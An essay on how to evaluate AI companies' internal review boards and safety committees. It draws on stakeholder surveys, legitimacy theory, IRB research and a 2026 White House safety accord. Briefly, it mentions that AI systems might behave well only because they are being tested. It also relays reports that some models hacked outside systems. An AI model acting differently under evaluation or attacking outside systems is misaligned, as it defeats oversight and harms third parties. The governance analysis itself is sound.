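# Evaluating internal AI review boards and safety committees through stakeholder perceptions

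## What internal AI review boards and safety committees do

An internal AI review body is a group inside an organisation that examines AI projects or releases and advises or decides on them. Companies give these groups names such as ethics board, deployment review board or safety committee, but the name does not reliably indicate how much power the group has. Some can delay a product launch, while others write advice that an executive may ignore. They are generally supposed to review systems that could hurt people, through accident or misuse, before the company builds or releases them.

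Outsiders seldom see a review body at work. Companies are much more willing to describe their procedures than to publish cases, so much of the evidence on whether a review body changes decisions, or whether people accept its right to make them, has to come from the people around it. These include the members, who sit on the body or staff it; the submitters, whose projects it reviews; the company's safety staff, executives and directors; and people outside the company whom its systems affect. A person's relation to the body, or stakeholder position, largely determines which parts of its work that person can see.

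### Four forms, and some companies that have them

An ethics board usually serves a whole company and draws its members from several departments. IBM formed one in 2019. In its account of the board's first five years, IBM (2024) says the board is responsible for "governance and decision-making" over the AI that the company develops, deploys and uses. The chief privacy officer and the company's AI ethics leader chair it together, and a committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees it. Employees in the business units, called Focal Points, review proposed uses of AI first, handling some risks themselves and forwarding other projects to the board. The assessment covers the data behind the technology, who will use it and where, and possible harmful secondary uses. It results in "guardrails", IBM's word for conditions on the use. This is IBM's own, rather celebratory, description. It gives no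 count of the cases that the board saw, changed or refused, and because it dates from November 2024, it cannot show how the board was working at the end of 2026.

A deployment review board, which some organisations call an algorithm review board, has the narrower job of reviewing a particular system at a particular checkpoint in its development. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, as the company described it around the end of 2023, recommends whether to continue developing or deploying a model, and under what safety and ethics conditions. Such a body may have no formal veto, but it has influence if the launch procedure requires its view, because a team then cannot easily launch without consulting it.

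Other companies rely on an advisory group of safety staff with the technical knowledge to interpret test results for executives. At OpenAI, this is the Safety Advisory Group. Above it is the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes both as part of current practice. The company carries out a safety review before each stage of a model's life, from research through internal use to public release. Staff may take the resulting determinations to the Safety Advisory Group, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The word "may" leaves open who chooses the cases that reach the advisory group, and a group that sees only selected cases can miss a dangerous one even if it works carefully.

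The last of the four forms is a safety committee of the board of directors. Unlike members of the other three, directors can replace senior executives, so management has to take their views seriously, while it can ignore an adviser's. But directors mostly work part-time and depend on what management tells them. Safety staff can see the evidence directly, but they have to think about keeping their managers' goodwill. A company that runs both kinds of body is presumably trying to combine the staff's knowledge with the directors' authority, and how well this works depends heavily on the information they share.

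### Bodies outside the company

Meta's Oversight Board often comes up in discussions of internal AI review boards, although it does different work. It sits outside the company and rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, report that it has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Its orders to leave a post up or take it down bound Meta, but its recommendations did not. By the board's own count, Meta adopted about three quarters of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the board, so they have a stake in how that record looks, and a partly adopted recommendation may have changed little. Still, the board's influence is easier to trace than that of any body described above, because it separates binding rulings from advice and Meta replies publicly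 to each.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints directors. It does not review projects, and product teams do not submit anything to it. According to Yoshino and Lemos, directors chosen by the trust now make up a majority of Anthropic's board. They also complain that the trust's governing agreement is not public, that trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders keep poorly understood powers to override the trust. An engineer at Anthropic could have a sensible opinion on whether the trust is independent, but a questionnaire for submitters would make no sense there because the trust does not review engineers' work.

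### The White House accord of September 2026

Committees of directors became a matter of public policy in the United States on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a deliberately light one-page pact that turns industry self-regulation into Washington's answer to a run of AI safety failures. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its terms at length. Each company is to:

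- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use;
- empower an internal team to check that those controls work and that someone fixes the faults;
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
- designate an "independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee all this, receive the reports and see that the company remedies the problems.

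Some news accounts loosened the wording of that last commitment. Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026) places the committees "within or alongside" the boards of directors, whereas Republic World quotes the text as "of the board". The difference is considerable because a committee of directors shares in the board's authority over management, while a panel alongside the board might have none. The quoted passages do not explain what makes a committee independent or expressly give it the power to stop a release, although directors could interpret "ensure any issues identified are remediated" to include that power.

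The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing the companies' promise. Some large developers did not join. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

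CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later set deadlines, agreeing at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. The White House used softer language for the directors' committees, saying the companies "will aim" to have one meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. At the end of 2026 the accord's committees were therefore still a plan, although OpenAI, for example, already had a committee of its own. The outside assessors were further along. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI gave Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems in November, partly to meet its commitments under the accord. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for talking to employees,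 settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. These assessors test the company's safeguards and publish findings, but they do not decide on releases.

### Five choices that shape a review body

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) groups the decisions a company faces when setting up such a body under five headings: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. The paper focuses on ethics boards at leading AI developers, but it defines an ethics board broadly, as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, so its questions fit all four forms. It gives arguments and example cases for the likely effects of each option but does not measure those effects, so its framework is best read as a list of things to find out about a body before asking anyone's opinion of it.

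The responsibilities of an internal review board or safety committee determine what it could achieve. Schuett and colleagues list six: advising the board of directors, overseeing model releases and publications, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk in general, interpreting its ethics principles, and giving whistleblowers someone to turn to. A body that only supports whistleblowers might still be worth having, even if it never takes part in release decisions. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they come to rely on the body's assessments. If the body can manage only a quick sanity check, the company could end up less safe than before.

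The main question about legal structure is whether the body is part of the company or outside it under a contract. Insiders get information more easily and know how the company works, but management can dismiss them or shut the body down, which makes it harder for them to keep objecting. Outsiders can object more freely but see mostly what the company chooses to show them.

Disputes over membership can end a board before it reviews anything. Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 and closed it a week later, after an outcry over some of the people it had appointed. It also matters who picks new members, who can remove them, what members know, and how much time they give. The former ethics board of Axon, a company that makes tasers and police cameras, had two official meetings a year, which may be enough to comment on a policy but is hardly enough to examine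 the test results for a complicated product.

The decision-making heading covers voting rules and, more importantly, what happens if the company disagrees with the board. Most review bodies cannot legally force a company to comply. Even if the company breaches a contract, the remedy is usually only compensation, which is little use to a board that wanted to stop a launch. Its members can still try to persuade the company, publicize their objections or resign. The resources heading covers money, information and access to outside experts. Information is the hardest of these to secure because the company supplies most of it and can omit details, delay them or bury them in a long document, even when no one intends to deceive the board.

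### One case from submission to override

Suppose a software company has built a coding agent, an AI system that writes programs and runs them on the customer's machines, and the product team wants to launch it in six weeks. This example is invented, but any case goes through roughly the same steps.

The team begins by filling in a form that describes what the agent does, who will use it, and what might go wrong. The most serious failure at this stage is not submitting a form at all. In 2022 Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned, as Schuett and colleagues recount. Those members could react because the announcement was public. If the product had been less publicized, they might never have known about it, though the engineers who built it would have. A team can also submit the form too late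 to matter, or describe the agent so blandly that reviewers see no reason to worry. Submitters are best placed to report both problems, but they are not the most willing to do so.

Someone then decides how much scrutiny the case deserves. At IBM, the Focal Points do this. A sorter might mistake our coding agent for an update to an existing product and treat it as routine. The board could not discover the mistake from its agenda, which contains only the cases that sorters sent up. People who sort cases for their own business unit understand the products well, but they may be reluctant to delay their colleagues. The sorter or the submitter could notice an error, as could an auditor who samples the cases that never reached the board.

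If the case does go up, the body needs evidence. For the coding agent, that would mean tests of whether it deletes files it should leave alone, whether an attacker can turn it against the customer, and what it does when an instruction is ambiguous. Schuett and colleagues give several reasons why such assessment is hard even for people who are trying. The risks change quickly, nobody has settled what level of risk is acceptable, and future systems might behave well in tests because they are being tested. There are also more ordinary problems. Testing may be cut short to meet a schedule, or a result nobody could explain may be left out of the summary. Safety staff who ran the tests will recognise these faults, but a member who reads a four-page summary probably will not.

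Only the people in the room can observe a committee's deliberation, and even they sometimes miss problems with it. Members can usually report whether they had the papers in time and whether the most senior person spoke first, but they are less able to report what they all overlooked. If no one in the group understands how coding agents fail, for example, members may still be pleased with how smoothly the meeting went.

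The body can approve the launch, approve it on conditions, ask for more evidence or refuse, or it can recommend one of these to an executive. If the quorum or the required majority is too high, the body may be unable to adopt any decision, which its members may not intend. The outcome then depends on whether the company treats the lack of a decision as a refusal or as permission. Submitters notice a refusal immediately because it delays their launch. A wrong approval goes unnoticed until the agent does harm, for example by wiping a customer's disk. The customer, who has probably never heard of the review body, is the first to find out.

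Most difficult cases probably end in conditions, and a rule written beforehand can determine what they are. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, reports that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out risk levels and the safeguards each requires, and that release therefore required stronger safeguards. The argument in such a case is mainly about which level applies, and the answer settles much of the rest. Our invented body has no such scale. It tells the product team to make the agent "ask before risky actions", and the team decides what counts as risky. Safety staff would see the weakness of that wording sooner than the executives who receive the minutes.

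After the launch, somebody also has to check that the condition is still being met, and reopen the case when the agent changes. This is easy to neglect because the project has left the review body's agenda and the team has moved on to the next version. Support staff and users are the first to notice when a safeguard stops working. Unless the company has given them a way to tell the review body, its members will go on believing that the condition worked.

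A submitter may appeal an unfavorable decision, and an executive may override the board. Neither is improper in itself, since a board's mistakes need some means of correction. Overrides become a problem when they leave no record, as when a product launches anyway or a warning gets no answer. Basu and Duball both relay a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. As Duball summarizes it, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. California has since sued OpenAI and, as ITPro reports, alleges an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. The newspaper's reading of the emails and the state's claims are not established findings, and a staff warning is different from a formal ruling by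 a review body. Still, these accounts indicate that the staff who gave the warnings and the executives who received them could describe what happened, while a director who saw only the final report perhaps could not.

### The institutional review board as a model

Research institutions have dealt with a similar problem for much longer through institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. An IRB checks whether the risks to participants are reasonable and whether they will have given informed consent, then approves the study plan, demands changes or rejects it. IRBs are standard in medicine and the social sciences but much less common in computer science. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an AI company's review board could act as an IRB with a wider brief, covering safety and ethics in general as well as the protection of research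 subjects.

Most of the tested methods for evaluating a review body also come from IRBs, largely for practical reasons. Universities and hospitals run many IRBs, which follow similar rules and each have a steady stream of applicants who have formed opinions of the process. Researchers can put the same questions to hundreds of people at dozens of institutions and learn whether the questions work. They can't do this with the safety committees of a handful of AI companies.

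Two differences limit how far the results carry over. The first is legal force. In the United States, federal rules require IRB approval for government-funded research and for most clinical trials. Under those rules, an institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved but may not allow one that it has refused. An applicant who thinks the board slow or foolish still has to go through it. An AI product team may be able to bypass its review body, and an executive may have the last word. A complaint that the body is "too strict" could therefore mean something quite different in an AI company, where the teams that found it too strict may have stopped submitting.

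An IRB also sees many similar studies, such as surveys of students or trials of related drugs, so its applicants can compare one decision with the next. A body that reviews frontier models might see only a few major releases a year, each with different capabilities from the last. Its submitters will often judge the whole institution from one or two reviews, and a change in their opinion from one year to the next may reflect a harder case more than a change in the quality of review.

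## What an evaluation should measure, and what opinions can show

Someone who calls a review board "good" might mean that it stopped a dangerous launch, that it gave her team a fair hearing, that it has the right to make such decisions, or only that it replies quickly. A board can succeed at any one of these and fail at the others. Before asking people about a board, an evaluator has to decide which of these claims the answers should support, and whether the people answering could know if those claims are true.

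### Effectiveness, outcomes and two kinds of legitimacy

Outcomes are what happens to products and people after the review body has decided. Effectiveness is how far the body changes decisions or harms from what they would have been without it. Outcomes alone do not prove that a body is effective or ineffective, because a careful product team might have built a safe product anyway, and a bad outcome might have been worse without review. Effectiveness is the hardest of these criteria to assess because measuring it always involves a comparison with something that did not happen.

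In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish two meanings of legitimacy that people often confuse. They discuss bodies such as the World Trade Organization. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. A review body has perceived legitimacy if the people concerned believe that it has the right to decide and that they should obey it. It has normative legitimacy if it deserves that belief, judged by standards that the evaluator has to state.

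Buchanan and Keohane add that recognising an institution's authority means having a reason to comply that does not depend on liking the particular rule. A product team that carries out a safety condition because it agrees with it therefore shows nothing about the board's legitimacy. The team's response to a condition it thinks is silly is more informative. They also argue that legitimacy demands less than justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and need working institutions in the meantime. A safety researcher could believe that the board gets many cases wrong and that everyone should still obey it while she argues for reform. An evaluator who asked only whether she agrees with the board's decisions would miss her support for its authority.

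People can also support an organisation for different reasons. In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) distinguishes pragmatic legitimacy, based on the audience's self-interest, from moral legitimacy, based on approval of what the organisation does, and cognitive legitimacy, based on people finding the organisation comprehensible and taking it for granted. One engineer might support the board because its approval protects him if something goes wrong, another because she thinks launches ought to be reviewed, and a third because he has never imagined a launch without it. All three might give the same survey answer, but the first will probably change his mind as soon as the board delays his product. Buchanan and Keohane would not count the first engineer's support as a belief in legitimacy, since they treat the right to rule as a moral matter that self-interest cannot settle.

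The two meanings are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) quotes the political theorist David Beetham, who objected to reducing legitimacy to belief. He held that a power relationship is legitimate because "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people under it. This suggests that an evaluator could check whether a board meets the staff's own standards. For example, staff might trust a board because they think the head of product cannot dismiss its members. If the board's charter shows that he can, the board has perceived legitimacy but fails by the staff's own standard.

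### Four boards and one faulty product

Suppose the coding agent from the invented case above deletes files outside its own project folder to make room when the disk fills up. Four companies are about to launch this agent, and no product team has noticed the fault. Each company sends the agent to its review board.

- **Trusted and effective.** A board member asks what happens when the disk is full. Nobody knows, so the team runs the test, loses a folder of data and spends two weeks on a repair. The engineers are embarrassed but grateful, and they rate the board highly.
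- **Trusted and useless.** The board gives the team a full hour, asks intelligent questions about everything except disk space, and sends written reasons two days later. Its only condition is a warning in the manual, which the team had already drafted. The engineers rate this board highly too, and the agent ships with the fault.
- **Resented and effective.** The board sends the form back twice, takes five weeks and explains nothing. Then it insists that the agent run in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine from which it cannot reach the customer's other files. The engineers think they lost five weeks for nothing. No customer ever loses a file, so they never learn otherwise.
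- **Resented and useless.** The board takes five weeks and spends them demanding a longer form. The team writes forty pages, changes nothing in the agent and launches it with the fault. Its engineers complain in much the same words as those who had to build the sandbox.

Asking the engineers only how satisfied they were would tell us which boards they liked, but not which ones caught the problem. Surveying more engineers would only measure their satisfaction more precisely. It would help to ask, "What did you change because of the review?" The team with the pleasant but useless board would have to answer "nothing", even if it liked the board. The team with the sandbox could describe it, but could not say whether it had prevented anything.

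A board can also meet some of the other criteria and fail the rest. If all the customers of the company with the trusted but useless board have enormous disks, they lose no files. The outcome is then as good as if the board had found the fault, but the board contributed nothing to it. If the chief executive of the company whose board did find the fault can dismiss any member who annoys him, an outsider could reasonably deny that the board should have the last word on safety, even though it has been effective and his engineers trust it.

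### Structure, process and outcome

Researchers who study health care quality face a similar difficulty, because patients can like a doctor who gives poor care. In 1966 the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed assessing care under three headings, quoted in *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong*. Structure is the conditions under which people provide care, such as staff and equipment. Process is the activities of care, such as diagnosis and treatment. Outcomes are the changes in patients and populations that can be attributed to the care. For a review board, structure would include its charter, membership, budget and place in the launch procedure. Process would be what happens to a case between submission and decision, and outcomes would be what happens to the product and the people it affects.

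*Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?* summarises Donabedian's view that good structures should promote good processes, which should in turn lead to better outcomes. That is a reasonable expectation, but an evaluator still has to check it. Donabedian also counted satisfaction as an outcome, which makes sense in medicine because the patient who reports it is the person the care is for. In AI review, the submitter fills in the questionnaire, but the board is meant to protect a customer or a stranger, so the submitter's satisfaction is not an outcome in the same sense.

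Coleman and Bouësseau (2008) argue in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* that the usual ways of checking research ethics committees, as IRBs are called in much of the world, do not measure outcomes. In the American government site visits they describe, inspectors read 20 to 35 randomly selected study plans and up to four years of minutes. Accreditation by the largest voluntary programme usually took 12 to 18 months and included interviews with dozens of people. Coleman and Bouësseau think these checks do some good, because they make committees write down their procedures and show whether committees follow them. But a record that a committee considered the risks of a study does not show that it weighed them well, or that the studies it approved had a better balance of risk and benefit than those it rejected.

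They also worry that this kind of inspection makes committees worse. Weighing risks against benefits involves value judgments with no clearly right answer, so some committees spend most of their time on the wording of consent forms, which seems easier to settle. Inspectors who look mainly at documents reward this focus, which can lead to longer forms that participants are less likely to understand.

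Coleman and Bouësseau would instead ask whether review improves participants' understanding of a study's risks and benefits, affects whether they take part, or changes their experience of the study or their attitude to research. They would also ask whether review makes research less risky or more responsive to the local community's needs, and whether researchers follow the committee's guidance. To answer the last question, they suggest collecting feedback from participants or sending actors to pose as participants. They admit that the broader questions are difficult. For example, injuries might rise after a country creates a committee because researchers have begun to study more serious diseases. Their article makes an argument and reports no measurements of any committee, so it shows that a committee can have good paperwork while its review is useless, but not how often this happens.

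The argument applies fairly directly to AI companies. The commitments in the White House accord are almost entirely about structure and process, so a company could meet them all without knowing whether its committee had made any model safer.

Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, divides the work of an IRB differently, into administration and decisions. Administration is easy to time and count, although the numbers can be misleading. Some IRBs measure waiting time from when an application arrives, others from when staff have found it complete. Hospitals adjust their performance figures for how ill their patients are, but IRBs have no similar adjustment for how difficult their studies are. A median waiting time also doesn't show the few cases that took very long, which are probably the ones most worth examining. An AI board with a median of four days might be efficient,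 or it might be leaving every hard case unresolved.

The quality of decisions is harder to quantify. Rosenfeld argues that an IRB should at least be consistent, treating similar studies alike and explaining any difference. He also considers it a fault to treat different cases identically. He would check whether the members at a meeting knew enough about the studies they reviewed, whether everyone had a voice, and whether the minutes are full enough for someone to re-examine the decisions later. Many IRBs keep minimal minutes because they worry about privacy and liability, which makes undisputed approvals hard to re-examine. That would be a serious gap for an AI board, since its worst mistakes are likely to be among its undisputed approvals. Consistency is a less useful measure for a board that reviews only a few frontier models a year. Rosenfeld asks IRBs to explain their reasons openly when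 they review novel research, and an AI board could at least do the same.

He also warns that improving administration can worsen decision quality, because the simplest way to speed up review is to do less of it. Submitters notice delays more readily than careless approvals, so a board that tries to improve its satisfaction scores will be tempted to speed up.

Rosenfeld opposes judging an IRB by the harm it prevents. He argues that its task is to decide whether a study's risks are justified, while most harm arises as research is carried out day to day, when other people are responsible for safety. It would also be very difficult to find a comparison group exposed to research without review. I find this a persuasive argument against evaluating an IRB by counting injuries, but it doesn't show that auditing paperwork is enough.

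Some of Coleman and Bouësseau's questions are close to the committee's own work, such as whether participants understand the consent form, which is also one of Rosenfeld's measures. Similarly, an evaluator of an AI board can check whether the product team met the board's conditions without tracing any harm.

### Why people accept decisions they dislike

Procedural justice is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, apart from what they decide. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began studying it experimentally in the 1970s. Tyler (2009), in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, divides it into fair decision-making, which includes letting people state their case and applying rules neutrally, and fair treatment, which includes being courteous and showing concern for the people involved.

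In Chicago's traffic court, for example, judges often dismissed cases without a hearing. According to *The Development of a Preference for Procedural Justice for Self and Others*, Tyler found that many of these defendants left unhappy, even though they had no fine to pay, because nobody had heard them. If they had cared only about the result, they should have been pleased.

A larger study that Tyler describes interviewed 1,656 residents of Oakland and Los Angeles about a recent experience with the police or courts. The fairness of the procedure predicted their willingness to accept the decision better than either the fairness or the favourability of the result. For whether they did as they were told, procedure and a favourable result mattered about equally. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the field, reports that the effects on compliance in this study were also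 much weaker than those on acceptance. A product team that says in a survey that it accepts the board's decision may therefore be less reliable about carrying it out than its answer suggests.

Other studies look at behaviour. MacCoun describes research on court-ordered arbitration in nine American states, where either side could reject the arbitrator's award and go to trial. People's decisions to accept the award were more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). This is a useful parallel for an advisory review board, whose advice a company can also reject. The closest evidence to an AI company's workforce is probably a questionnaire of 540 corporate bankers. Tyler reports that those who saw their employer's authority as legitimate were more likely to follow its rules, defer to it voluntarily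 and cooperate. None of these people was submitting work to a safety board, and the field studies show associations that could have several causes. MacCoun thinks that influence almost surely runs both ways, so an engineer who already believes in the board may judge its procedures more favourably.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the effect. Thibaut and Walker thought that people value a chance to speak because it helps them get a better result. Tyler and Allan Lind argued that people take respectful treatment as a sign that they are valued members of the group. Lind and Kees van den Bos later proposed that people who cannot judge a result directly use the fairness of the procedure as a substitute. Most direct tests of this last idea took place in laboratories. If it also holds for AI review, submitters' opinions of a board's effectiveness may largely reflect how fair they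 found its procedure, because they can rarely tell whether a decision prevented harm.

MacCoun worries that authorities can exploit this. He describes a judge at a settlement conference where the lawyers were satisfied with the terms but one client still wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement. A review board could do the same with a worried safety researcher by giving her a respectful hearing after the executives have fixed the launch date. She might report that the process was fair, which would be correct by the usual measures.

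Fair treatment does not lead everyone to accept a decision. In experiments MacCoun cites, people with independent evidence that a defendant was innocent considered a conviction unfair no matter how properly the trial was run. Safety staff who are certain that a model is dangerous may react the same way to its approval. A fair hearing can also make a refusal more painful, because the loser has nobody else to blame. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* discusses this as one reason the usual effect of fair treatment sometimes weakens or reverses.

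People outside the company usually get no hearing. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* argues that when authorities decide on behalf of others, those affected ask whether they were included and given reasons, and whether the burdens were distributed proportionately. A board could satisfy every submitter and still do none of these things for people outside the company.

### Three uses of an opinion

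Opinions are direct evidence of perceived legitimacy, because perceived legitimacy consists of what people believe. An engineer can be wrong about whether the board prevented an accident, but she is unlikely to be wrong about whether she feels obliged to obey it, though she might conceal the feeling. Researchers also have to choose what to ask. Tyler describes three common approaches, which ask about felt obligation to obey, trust, and how warm or cold people's feelings are. The answers usually correlate. A useful check on them is whether teams submit their projects and keep to the board's conditions.

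Opinions can also include testimony about the review process, and the value of that testimony depends on what the person saw. Rosenfeld suggests regularly asking IRB members whether they feel heard, because a few people often dominate the discussion. Minutes that show who spoke don't reveal whether the others had given up trying. A submitter can say whether the board asked for the test results and whether its reasons made sense, but not how carefully the members discussed her case after she left the room.

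Opinions are weak evidence of outcomes. Respondents have not seen what would have happened without the board, and many do not know what actually happened. A specific report is more useful than a general rating, such as four out of five for "keeps users safe", because an evaluator can investigate it. If a support worker says that three customers have lost files, for example, the evaluator can look for those customers.

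| Criterion | Best evidence | What opinions add |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Charter, membership, budget and launch procedure | Testimony on whether practice matches the written rules |
| Administration | Dates, error counts and the full spread of waiting times | Reasons for delays, and news of projects that teams never submitted |
| Quality of decisions | Case files and reasons, compared across similar cases | Testimony on whether papers came in time and members could speak freely |
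| Perceived legitimacy | What the people concerned say they believe, checked against whether they submit projects and keep to conditions | Direct evidence |
| Normative legitimacy | An argument from stated standards, together with facts about the body | The standards people hold, and facts that documents omit |
| Effectiveness | A comparison with what the company would have done without review | Testimony about particular changes, but otherwise weak evidence |
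| Outcomes | Incident records and tests of released systems | Leads to unreported harm, but otherwise weak evidence |

### Testing one published set of criteria

Yoshino and Lemos offer three criteria for effective oversight of an AI company. First, the overseers should be independent and representative. They should be able to bind the company, control their own membership and keep their funding whatever they decide, and they should come from many regions and cultures. Second, they should apply standards that the company cannot change for its convenience, such as human rights law or a charter it committed to in advance. Third, the public should be able to see what the overseers decide, how they decide it and how the company responds.

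Yoshino and Lemos call this effective oversight, but their criteria mostly describe structure and process. The company with the trusted but useless board could meet all three criteria by moving the board outside the company, guaranteeing its funding, recruiting members from five continents, making its decisions binding under a fixed charter and publishing its opinion on the coding agent. The agent would still delete files. The board that found the fault would fail the criteria, because the company appoints and pays its members and publishes nothing. The criteria are better suited to judging normative legitimacy, which depends heavily on who can dismiss the members. Even for that purpose, no board inside a company could fully meet them, so an internal board's failure to do so would mainly reflect its position inside the company.

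The criteria closely resemble the design of the Oversight Board, including its reliance on international human rights law. Both authors sit on the board and call it a work in progress. Still, a body is likely to do well on criteria that its own members drew from it. The case for transparency has some independent support. Well before the board existed, Buchanan and Keohane argued that a legitimate global institution must let outsiders help it criticise and revise its goals, which they can hardly do if its decisions are secret.

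The demand for a public response also partly answers Coleman and Bouësseau's question about guidance. However, a company can announce that it has adopted a recommendation and then carry it out badly, which the employees responsible for the work would know.

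## How a survey compares the actual board with an ideal one

Employees' general opinions of a review board, such as "the board is fine," don't show what to improve. One of the more widely used tools for getting specific answers comes from research ethics. In 2005 Gerald Koocher, a psychologist, and Patricia Keith-Spiegel published the IRB Researcher Assessment Tool (IRB-RAT), a questionnaire for scientists who submit studies to an institutional review board. Respondents rate 45 statements that could describe a board, once for an ideal board and once for the board they actually deal with. The ideal–actual gap is the ideal rating minus the actual rating.

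Typical statements are "An IRB that reviews protocols in a timely fashion", "An IRB that treats investigators with respect" and "An IRB that views protection of human participants as its primary function". A protocol is the written plan of a study. For the ideal rating, scientists judge how important each quality is to doing their best work, from 1 ("Not important") to 7 ("Absolutely essential"). For the actual rating, they judge how well each statement describes their own board, from 1 ("Not at all descriptive") to 7 ("Highly descriptive").

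The statements fall into eight themes. *Cross-cultural validation of the IRB Researcher Assessment Tool* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested a Chinese version that kept all 45 statements. The counts below come from that version.

| Theme | Statements | An example, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice | 7 | Gives a full rationale for the changes it demands |
| Interactional justice | 5 | Works with investigators to resolve disagreements |
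| Absence of bias | 5 | Members with a conflict of interest abstain |
| Sensitivity and commitment to science | 5 | Does not suppress research to avoid outside criticism |
| Competence | 8 | Members know the procedures and the law |
| Outreach | 4 | Offers advice while investigators are still drafting |
| Formal functioning, structure and composition | 7 | Keeps accurate records |
| Upholding participants' rights | 4 | Acts promptly when an investigator violates its rulings |

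The questionnaire draws on fairness research by Tyler and others. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015) explain in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* that it is based on procedural justice and on interactional justice, which concerns how politely a board treats people and how well it explains itself. Of the 45 statements, 17 cover these two kinds of justice and the absence of bias. The questionnaire is therefore probably better at showing whether submitters think a board is fair than whether its decisions are right.

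### What the second rating adds

Ratings of an actual board are easier to interpret when respondents also rate an ideal one. In *Perspectives of Singaporean biomedical researchers and research support staff*, Labude, Shen and colleagues (2020) report that respondents gave their boards almost identical actual ratings for having more than one lay member (4.83) and for fully explaining required changes and refusals (4.84). The ideal ratings were 4.51 for lay members and 6.43 for explanations. Respondents therefore thought their boards fell about 1.6 points short of the ideal on explanations but slightly exceeded it on lay members.

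Rajab, Alkawi and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a University's Institutional Review Board Based on Campus Feedback*, wrote their own questionnaire for a Saudi university. Only 8% of the people they contacted replied, and 52 of those who replied had submitted a proposal. Half of the 52 were satisfied with the review procedures, but satisfaction alone doesn't show whether they received excellent reviews or expected very little. The question about reasons for dissatisfaction was more informative. Of the 19 people who gave any, 15 complained about how long reviews took and 14 about unexplained criticism. A university could act on those complaints, but it still wouldn't know how much longer people would wait for better explanations.

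The gap between ideal and actual ratings is hard to interpret because the ideal scale measures how important a statement is, while the actual scale measures how accurately it describes the board. A gap of zero therefore means only that the two numbers match. The gap also combines the errors of both answers, so it can be less reliable than either. Respondents can also rate everything as important, since they don't have to choose between statements. In Singapore, 43 of the 45 statements had an average ideal rating above 5.6, so differences between the gaps came mostly from the actual ratings. Researchers could learn more about the ideal board by asking respondents which three statements they would keep if the board could manage only three.

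### What American and Singaporean researchers wanted

Keith-Spiegel, Koocher and their colleague Barbara Tabachnick first used the tool with 886 American scientists, about two thirds of them in the social and behavioural sciences. The scientists' ratings of an ideal board became the baseline for later studies. *Performance of IRBs in China* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the highest and lowest of these ratings. The scientists rated timely review highest, at 6.43, followed by members who keep personal biases out of their evaluations (6.17) and a board that upholds participants' rights while facilitating research (6.10). They rated having more than one member from the public lowest, at 2.68. They did not place protecting participants as the board's primary function in the top five.

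The Singapore survey was much smaller. Labude and colleagues asked research institutions and a college of clinician scientists to forward an anonymous online questionnaire, so they could not calculate a response rate. Of 117 eligible people, 98 answered some general questions about the effects of review and 71 finished the IRB-RAT. Some may have dropped out because its 45 statements require 90 ratings. Only five of the 71 who finished were IRB members.

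Besides adapting the wording to local law, Labude and colleagues made two changes to the tool. The original procedure has respondents rate all 45 statements for the ideal board and then again for the actual one. To save time and effort, one change had respondents give both ratings for each statement before moving to the next. This seems sensible for busy people, but seeing the two scales side by side may prompt them to rate the boards differently. Labude and colleagues did not compare the two procedures.

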